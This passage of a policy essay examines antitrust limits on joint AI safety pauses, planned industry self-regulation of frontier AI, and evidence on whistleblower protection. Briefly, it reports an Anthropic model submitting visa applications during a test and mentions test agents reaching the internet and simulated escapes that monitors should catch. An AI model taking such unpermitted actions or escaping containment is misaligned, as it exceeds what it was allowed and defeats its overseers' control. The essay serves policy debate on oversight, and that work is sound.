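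The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was blunter on 15 September, saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation could keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, declined to prejudge the question, according to Yildirim. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the administration had described the companies' request as "moat-digging", and that they had sought a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption goes well beyond the safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

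None of these remarks establishes what a company may do. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to address AI safety specifically. The Mercatus Center, a research centre with similar views, asked them to apply the rule of reason to joint safety testing and standards. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

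### Tools that already exist

A company that does not want to wait for the guidelines can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its planned collaboration in detail, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department said it did not intend to challenge a platform on which companies would share information about cyberattacks. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

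A favourable letter does not bind a state attorney general or a customer, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. The department can also change its mind. But it normally publishes the request and its answer, so the public would learn what the companies planned to do together. Developers have disclosed much less about their current exchanges.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, gives joint research firmer protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, including joint experiments and prototype testing. If the companies notify both agencies in time, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses, rather than triple that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions that respond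 to a specific danger.

| | 1984 research act | Business review letter | Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Probably, within a joint research project | Available | Covers listed threats |
| Testing each other's models | Probably | Available | May cover sharing the results |
| Setting a common standard | Protects qualifying standards bodies, but not their members | Available | No |
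| Agreeing to delay | No | Available, but approval is uncertain | No |

In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that a state could let developers coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long accepted state-authorised limits on competition, but only if the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises the companies. For pauses to be lawful, California officials would therefore have to review what the developers agreed, which requires expertise that the state is only beginning to hire.

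The most reliable solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at a defined level of danger. Felstead points out that companies obeying a legal duty are not conspiring. Officials would also decide when the pause began and ended, which would address much of the suspicion that the companies want to protect their own position. Passing such a law would be politically difficult because President Trump opposes new limits on AI and Congress has not agreed on any.

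### The European Union

EU law draws a similar distinction. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and regulators do not need to prove the effects of the most harmful kinds, such as agreements to limit output. Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend any agreement, but they must prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. A pause could in theory pass this test.

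In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The companies were allowed to hold technical meetings, but not to use them to agree to limit how well they cleaned the exhaust.

The Commission does not seem to have said how it would treat an agreement between AI developers. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the Commission's top competition official thinks rivalry between developers protects against AI risks. Amodei and the other supporters of a slowdown fear that this rivalry makes developers take those risks.

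## Can an industry body hold its own members to account?

An industry body can control its members only if they lose more by breaking its rules than by following them. In finance and nuclear power, much of that loss comes from a government regulator. In September 2026, two AI schemes emerged without a regulator's backing: a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, and a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House.

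### The planned Standards Authority

The three companies have tentatively named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the fullest account of the plan. It adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the federal version. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

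The authority would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made voluntarily;
- accrediting the organisations and people who audit developers.

The companies have not decided whether the authority would also run tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models. Some people in the working group think the office has too few resources and want to supplement its tests, but the group has not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

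Membership is also undecided. The authority would define which models are powerful enough to need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably stay outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became powerful enough.

The working group has discussed several candidates for chief executive and chair, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing office. 李 cautions that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject unusually well, but METR might want accreditation from the authority, and OpenAI would be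 a member of the authority.

The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not seem to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a set of rules.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

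Each company made four commitments:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
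4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, but a bank supervisor can punish a bank whose controls fail. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nobody outside a company can enforce a moral obligation. The accord sets no penalty, and its four commitments do not specify what records an auditor may see, what makes an auditor independent, or whether the public will learn the results. A company could hire a friendly auditor, show it a few documents and keep the auditor's report secret without breaking the third commitment.

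The promises could still have some legal effect. If OpenAI told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. California's SB 53 could also apply if the statement concerned catastrophic risk. These laws punish a company for lying about its audit, but they would not punish one that admitted it had skipped the audit.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place by 31 December. Each also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls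 by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then. The December statement names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI, which the September reports named.

The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet every date on the list and enter February without anyone having checked any of its controls.

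The task force has sometimes been firmer. In October it told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Later that month the task force commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and began a 120-day period for advising on policy (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February. The accord leaves room for stricter rules, since the companies accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

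Neither the accord's commitments nor the reported plans for the Standards Authority mention whistleblowers. Suppose a safety tester at Google discovered that the internal team was hiding failed controls from the auditor. The accord gives the tester no right to tell the auditor or the board committee, and no protection for doing so. SB 53 would not protect a report to the auditor either, because outside auditors are not among the people who can receive protected reports. The signatories could easily fix this by letting staff speak to the auditor in confidence.

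### FINRA and the law behind it

The Standards Authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can bar people from the industry. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close.

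The industry pays for FINRA and supplies some of its board, but the government has final authority over it. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

An industry body with real penalties can still go easy on its most powerful members until a regulator intervenes. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police those dealers but had let them influence how it enforced its rules. The SEC censured it in 1996, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The economists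 had worked from published price data, but frontier developers publish nothing comparable about their internal tests.

### INPO and the fear of another accident

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each site and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know about it. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance costs.

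Embarrassing members did not always work. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years while its owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the company's senior management, and its two top executives soon left. INPO had found the problem first, but its criticism had far more effect after the regulator closed the plant.

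Nuclear companies also had unusual reasons to help each other. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so a company lost no customers by teaching another to run its reactor better. They all feared that one more serious accident would turn the public against every plant. AI developers have some reason to share that fear, since the Hugging Face breach brought regulators to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, and can gain business when a rival fails.

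### Responsible Care and what happened without penalties

The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years, the programme did not require outside certification that members followed the codes, and the association does not seem to have expelled any member for ignoring them.

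Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report the chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those expected of a facility of its size in the same part of the industry. They then combined the results for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

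Members improved no faster than other companies, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. They had also tended to pollute more than comparable companies to begin with, so the programme may have attracted companies that needed a better reputation.

The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to join and reported their own releases. It would also have hidden some of the benefit if Responsible Care had pushed non-members to clean up. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), which tried to correct for companies' choice to join, was even less favourable. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants.

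The association later began requiring outside certification. The White House Accord includes outside auditors from the start, so it is stronger than early Responsible Care in that respect, but it is just as weak on penalties.

| | Who has to join | Who checks | What a failing member faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | FINRA, under SEC oversight | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |
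| INPO | Nobody by law, but every reactor operator belongs | Teams that include staff from other plants | A bad grade among peers, higher insurance costs and possible action by the regulator |
| Early Responsible Care | Members of the trade association | The companies themselves | Expulsion in theory |
| Standards Authority | Undecided | Accredited auditors, perhaps the authority too | Not announced |
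| White House Accord | Nobody | An auditor the company hires | No stated penalty |

### The case for letting the industry do it

Companies can act faster than Congress. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors about three months after signing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act, the strongest of three recent federal bills, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. An industry body could also revise a test as soon as a new model made it obsolete, while a legislature might need years.

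The industry also has the experts and the computers. Demis Hassabis, whose July proposal inspired the Standards Authority, wrote that funding for such a body would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", according to an AFP story in The Straits Times. He argued that without such funding the body would struggle to hire the best people and pay for large-scale tests. A government office that pays civil-service salaries has trouble competing with companies that pay engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year.

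The remaining advantage of an industry evaluator is that AI developers might be more open with it than with a regulator. INPO's teams see a plant's mistakes partly because the plant's managers know the findings will stay confidential. But AI developers might use what they learned about each other to win customers, which nuclear companies could not do with what they learned in each other's control rooms. Developers would therefore want the evaluator to have its own staff, with strict limits on what those staff could pass to other members.

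All of this supports having the industry pay for and carry out much of the work. It gives much less reason to let the industry decide what happens to a company that fails, and FINRA shows that these roles can be separate.

### The case against

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the authority's founders, its best-known members and probably its main source of money. If the authority expelled one of them, it would lose much of its income and credibility, while the expelled company could keep selling its models. Nobody has announced what enforcement powers the authority would have. In the days before Stan reported the plan, Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves.

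Standards can also keep out small developers that cannot afford an accredited audit for every release. Open models raise a harder problem, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A standard that required monitoring after release would effectively ban open models, even if its drafters had only services like ChatGPT in mind. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the companies' plan a cartel, says he accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them.

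Smaller companies had a similar complaint about the government that summer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House reached a voluntary framework with leading AI companies in August but did not publish it. Developers cannot prepare for tests they are not allowed to read. The Standards Authority could avoid this problem by publishing its drafts and giving smaller companies a vote on them.

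Critics also fear that self-regulation will replace law. The White House gave them some reason to by asking the companies to agree on standards first. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said after the accord that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The companies also keep adding pledges. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

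So far the pledges have not stopped legislators from trying to regulate AI. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal proposals that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. The pledges' influence on legislators will be tested if a bill gets close to a vote and the companies argue that the authority has made the bill unnecessary.

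### What would make the planned body work?

Testing before release matters only if a failed test has consequences. Suppose accredited testers found that OpenAI's next model could help someone make a pathogen, and OpenAI wanted to release it anyway. The authority could publish the result or refuse a certificate, but customers might not care. If it ordered a delay, it could face an antitrust case, which a government decision would mostly avoid. One of the three bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require federal approval before release and rely on independent organisations to verify models. The authority's tests could supply evidence for deciding whether to approve a model.

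For incident reports, INPO is the better model. It collects reports of problems at one plant and warns the others, while plants separately report serious events to the federal regulator. The Standards Authority could likewise send a confidential warning to every member within a day, provided this did not replace the reports that state laws require. It would still miss incidents that a company failed to recognise or chose to hide, so it could also accept reports from employees and require members to promise not to enforce confidentiality agreements against them. That promise would be weaker than a statute, but a member that broke it would be accountable to a body outside the company.

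Turning voluntary promises into standards could repeat the chemical industry's mistake. Responsible Care's codes mostly told companies which management practices to adopt, without setting targets for cutting pollution. A rule that every developer must have a monitoring team would be just as easy to satisfy on paper. A better rule would require monitors to cover every training run and catch a set share of simulated escapes, with the results published. Outsiders could then compare members' performance with that of other developers, as King and Lenox did for pollution in the chemical industry.

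A common standard could also stop companies from quietly dropping promises when competition gets harder. If the authority had made Anthropic's original commitment to pause a minimum requirement, for example, Anthropic would have needed the authority's approval to weaken it. But members may agree only on what the least careful of them already does.

Accrediting auditors may be an industry body's most useful function and the easiest to abuse. Today a developer that dislikes METR's findings can stop inviting METR, but other developers can still work with it. If members had to use accredited auditors, an auditor that lost its accreditation could lose all of its clients at once. An auditor that had criticised one of the body's founders would therefore have good reason to soften its next report.

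IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the related problem of who chooses the watchdogs. One answer comes from company accounting. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress ended accountants' role as the main regulators of their own profession and created a separate board, under the SEC, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI developers could fund a similar board without controlling its appointments. The board could also assign an auditor to each developer, so that auditors wouldn't have to please a company to be rehired.

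## Have whistleblower protections made companies behave better in other industries?

Whistleblower protections seem to have made companies behave better in other industries, at least where retaliation was expensive and a regulator followed up on reports. In the United States, workplace injuries fell 11 to 13% after state courts stopped employers from firing people who complained. Companies' accounts also looked less suspicious after the government began paying informants. These findings apply only partly to AI, because its dangers are harder to prove and few officials can judge them.

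The effect is difficult to measure because companies with serious problems attract more reports, so a simple comparison might make the companies with the most whistleblowers look the most dishonest. Protection can also help officials discover more offences even if companies are committing fewer. The better studies therefore look for an outside event, such as a court ruling, that made reporting safer or more profitable for some workers but not others.

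### Who exposes fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous and kept 216 cases. They then read about 800 news items per case to find out who had exposed the fraud. Someone other than the company exposed it in 152 cases. They credit employees with 17% of these, more than any other group, auditors with about 10% and the SEC with 7%.

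Money seems to have encouraged employees to report. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so healthcare workers have a better chance of such an award. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and that neither heavier regulation nor flatter management explained the gap. But their sample included only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the healthcare figure depends on a few people.

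Legal protection without a financial award had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees of listed companies in 2002, the share of fraud cases that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. This doesn't prove that the protection failed, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% in the same period, which could have lowered employees' share even if they reported as often as before. The study covers only about two years after the act, and it necessarily excludes frauds that companies never attempted because they feared a whistleblower.

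### Do cash awards work?

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a better test of the effect of financial rewards. Between 1994 and 2007, three federal appeals courts made rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect to win under the False Claims Act. One let whistleblowers recover more than they had claimed in their first complaint. Each ruling applied only in that court's part of the country. The judges were interpreting the law, so their rulings should have had little to do with whether local companies had become more dishonest.

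The researchers examined 5,138 lawsuits and found that the affected districts received 6.9% more of them after the rulings. The government also spent 36.5% longer investigating cases there, and a slightly larger share ended in a settlement, which suggests that the additional cases were not mostly baseless. Whistleblowers can sometimes choose where to sue, but lawsuits did not fall in other districts, so the increase probably did not come just from whistleblowers moving their cases.

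The study also followed the whistleblowers afterwards. By their own accounts, only 21% of employees escaped retaliation, and employers fired more than a third. Their annual income was later about 8.6%, or $6,500, lower than that of similar colleagues, while the average expected award was about $140,000. The actual income losses may be larger, because the researchers estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived. This method would show no loss for someone who lost a good job but didn't move.

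More lawsuits do not necessarily mean less fraud. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested whether the SEC's whistleblower award programme, which began in 2011, had a deterrent effect. Because the programme applied to every listed company at once, there was no obvious comparison group. But 17 states and the District of Columbia already paid people who exposed financial fraud against the state. If a state pension fund owned shares in a company, cheating its shareholders could count as cheating the state. Whistleblowers at companies in which these funds held shares had therefore been eligible for payment for years, while those at other companies first became eligible in 2011.

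Berger and Lee measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them. The newly exposed companies' scores fell by 12 to 22% relative to the others. The earlier state laws had reduced scores by 11.5%. The F-score doesn't depend on anyone catching the fraud, so an increase in detection can't hide a fall in fraud. But a lower score may also mean that a company has become better at making its accounts look normal. The estimated effect also depends on the method, since Lee had estimated only 7% for the state laws in an earlier dissertation. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) used two different measures of the accounts and also found a deterrent effect.

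### What companies do after a report

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied 317 listed companies whose employees had complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) of retaliation for whistleblowing between 2003 and 2010. OSHA is the federal workplace safety regulator, but it also handles retaliation complaints under many other laws. Compared with similar companies, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years afterwards. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde explains that a complaint warns managers that regulators may look at them more closely.

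Matching each company with similar ones removes only some of the difference between troubled and healthy companies. An employee is most likely to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly, and the company might then have improved even without the complaint. POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* notes that the study also leaves out whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint, so the results provide little evidence about companies that listened to an employee without a dispute.

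Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer problems later. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years (NAVEX Global, 2018). Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, explain that many reports can be a sign that managers want to hear about problems early.

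Troubled companies attracting more reports cannot explain the result, because companies with busy hotlines would then have faced more lawsuits. The more likely problem is that well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Companies with busy hotlines were also older and more profitable. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells hotline software, and Anthropic is among its customers.

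### Protection and workplace injuries

The evidence most relevant to AI safety is about physical harm. American employers could traditionally fire workers for any reason, including complaining about a dangerous machine. From the 1970s, state courts made an exception for dismissals that violated public policy, first protecting workers who claimed compensation for an injury and later whistleblowers. Only California had such an exception in 1970, but 42 states had one by 1990.

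*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared injuries in states that had adopted the exception with those in states that had not yet adopted it. Injury and illness rates fell by 11 to 13%, starting the year after adoption, and stayed lower for several years. Employers also complied better with safety rules. Because the states acted at different times, a nationwide improvement in safety cannot explain the difference.

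State statutes with the same purpose had weaker effects on average, and reduced injuries substantially only where the penalties were high. Under the courts' exception, workers could win punitive damages, which can far exceed lost wages. The exception also protected compensation claims, which raise an employer's insurance costs, so some of the improvement may have come from those claims and not from whistleblowing.

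Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) isolated the effect of workers' fear of losing their jobs by studying large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits give workers less to lose from being fired, regardless of how safe their company is. After the increases, workers sent OSHA more safety complaints, and OSHA found more violations. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. An earlier version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No real law is that effective, so this is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of job protection.

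Regulators can also get more reports by telling workers where to send them. OSHA issues a press release when the penalty for a violation exceeds a set threshold. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compared places where a penalty exceeded that threshold with places in the same state where it did not. The preliminary results cover 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023. Tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, mainly when the release mentioned the whistleblower programme or a news outlet covered it. OSHA then carried out more inspections and found more violations, and injuries fell. The increase in tips lasted only about six months, so a regulator would have to keep publicising its channel.

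### Aviation's reports without blame

The aviation industry encourages workers to report their own mistakes as well as other people's. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when to descend and crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

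The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has received the reports since 1976. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the system too. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

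In return, reporters get limited immunity. The FAA may not use their reports to punish them, except when a report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence as long as the violation was inadvertent, they reported it to NASA within ten days, and they had a clean record for the previous five years.

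NASA has received more than two million reports. It is hard to say how much safer they have made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Researchers also cannot use the number of reports to measure how common an error is, since people choose whether to report.

A similar system for AI could collect near misses, such as a test agent that reaches the internet but does no damage. An engineer who had wrongly allowed a test to continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026, could explain the mistake to people who wanted to prevent the next one. But the FAA's promise is valuable to pilots because the FAA controls their licences. AI engineers have no licence and mainly fear their employer, so the employer would have to offer the immunity. Many airlines already do something like this in a separate programme, where they review reports with the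 FAA and usually a union, and generally agree not to discipline the person who reported.

Hiding the source would also be harder in AI. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft every day, while only a few companies train frontier models. Even without names, an account of an unusual escape might reveal which developer, and perhaps which team, it came from.

### What disclosure costs

Dey and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the lawsuits they studied ended in a settlement, and they infer that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. Kuang, Lee and Qin (2021) found in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies* that companies facing an allegation paid higher audit fees whether or not it had substance. Awards do not seem to make baseless claims more common. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare,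 where awards are more common, than in other industries.

Some employees may also report for selfish reasons, such as to gain legal protection when they expect to be fired or to take revenge after being fired. In 29% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues knew the employee's name, the employee had also sued for wrongful dismissal. They could not tell whether these employees had been fired for speaking up or had spoken up because they were fired. A self-interested report can still be true, so investigators need to check the evidence whatever the motive.

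Nobody seems to have measured how often whistleblowers expose trade secrets or security details. The False Claims Act reduces the risk by keeping new lawsuits secret from the public and the accused company while the government investigates. Most stay secret for about two years, which would be far too long for a warning about next month's model. Leaks to the public have no such protection. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) studied a leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven. Banks known to help tax evaders lost market value, but those with no known ties to evasion did not, so the leak seems to have done little financial harm to innocent banks. A leaked method for defeating a model's safeguards, however, could harm people with no connection to the developer.

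The risk to open discussion inside companies is plausible but poorly measured. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a 2026 theoretical model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who could fix it or report it. The manager shares the information when whistleblower awards are moderate, but keeps quiet when they are very large because the employee is likely to report the defect. The defect may then remain, and nobody else can report it. In laboratory experiments, people also cooperated less with colleagues who might report them.

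Real companies may react less strongly. Dey and colleagues found that higher awards did not make employees less likely to raise the problem internally before suing, though this does not show that managers kept talking to employees. Some corporate complaints about awards deserve scepticism. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* cites earlier research showing that companies that lobbied over the SEC's programme had weaker internal compliance systems than those that did not.

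### Which findings carry over to AI?

The finding that workers report more when retaliation costs them less probably applies to AI, but the financial protection would have to be much larger. Higher unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an engineer who stood to lose several hundred thousand dollars in shares. The injury research suggests that penalties for employers matter too. SB 53's fine for retaliation is too small to matter, so most of the deterrence would have to come from employees' lawsuits. The double back pay in S. 1792 would be a stronger deterrent, especially if it covered equity.

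Company promises not to retaliate against whistleblowers are a poor substitute for penalties. All the leading American AI developers make such promises. But the American Accounting Association reports an experiment in which explicit assurances against retaliation had the opposite of the intended effect, perhaps because they reminded people of a danger they had not been thinking about.

Publicizing reporting channels would cost little and would probably help. Many of the AI workers AIWI surveyed did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. California's Attorney General could announce which kinds of reports about AI the office accepts and describe an anonymized case in which it acted on one.

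The benefits in workplace safety also depended on inspectors. OSHA has written rules, and its staff can visit a factory and see that a machine has no guard. Managers who expect such a visit have a reason to fix the machine first. An AI developer has less to fear from a whistleblower's report if nobody at the agency that receives it can assess it.

How much this matters depends on what the employee reports. Suppose a tester says that the company skipped a biological weapons test that its published safety framework required. This resembles fraud because the company broke a known rule and its records should show whether it ran the test. An investigator with little knowledge of AI could confirm it, so the research on fraud is a reasonable guide. Now suppose the company ran the test and the tester thinks it was too easy. Competent experts might disagree, and the records would not show who was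 right. If the company released the model and nothing happened, that could mean the tester was wrong or the public was lucky. None of the studies of fraud or injuries shows that protection improves decisions of this kind.

Cash awards would be hard to adapt to AI. Under the False Claims Act and the SEC's program, informants receive a share of the money the government collects, but a warning that prevents a disaster produces no money to share. Penalties for breaking AI laws could fund awards, but these penalties are often too small. If California paid informants 10 to 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, as the SEC does with larger sums, they would receive $100,000 to $300,000, well below the median yearly pay of Anthropic's engineers. European fines can be much larger, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive does not require countries to pay awards.

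Researchers will also struggle to measure whether protection works in AI. Johnson and colleagues could compare injuries across dozens of states over many years, but there are only a few frontier developers, most of them in California, and the catastrophes that worry people most have not happened. The number of reports to California's Attorney General will be hard to interpret. A more useful measure would be how often a report led a developer to repeat a test, fix a safeguard or delay a release, but no American law requires companies to publish that.
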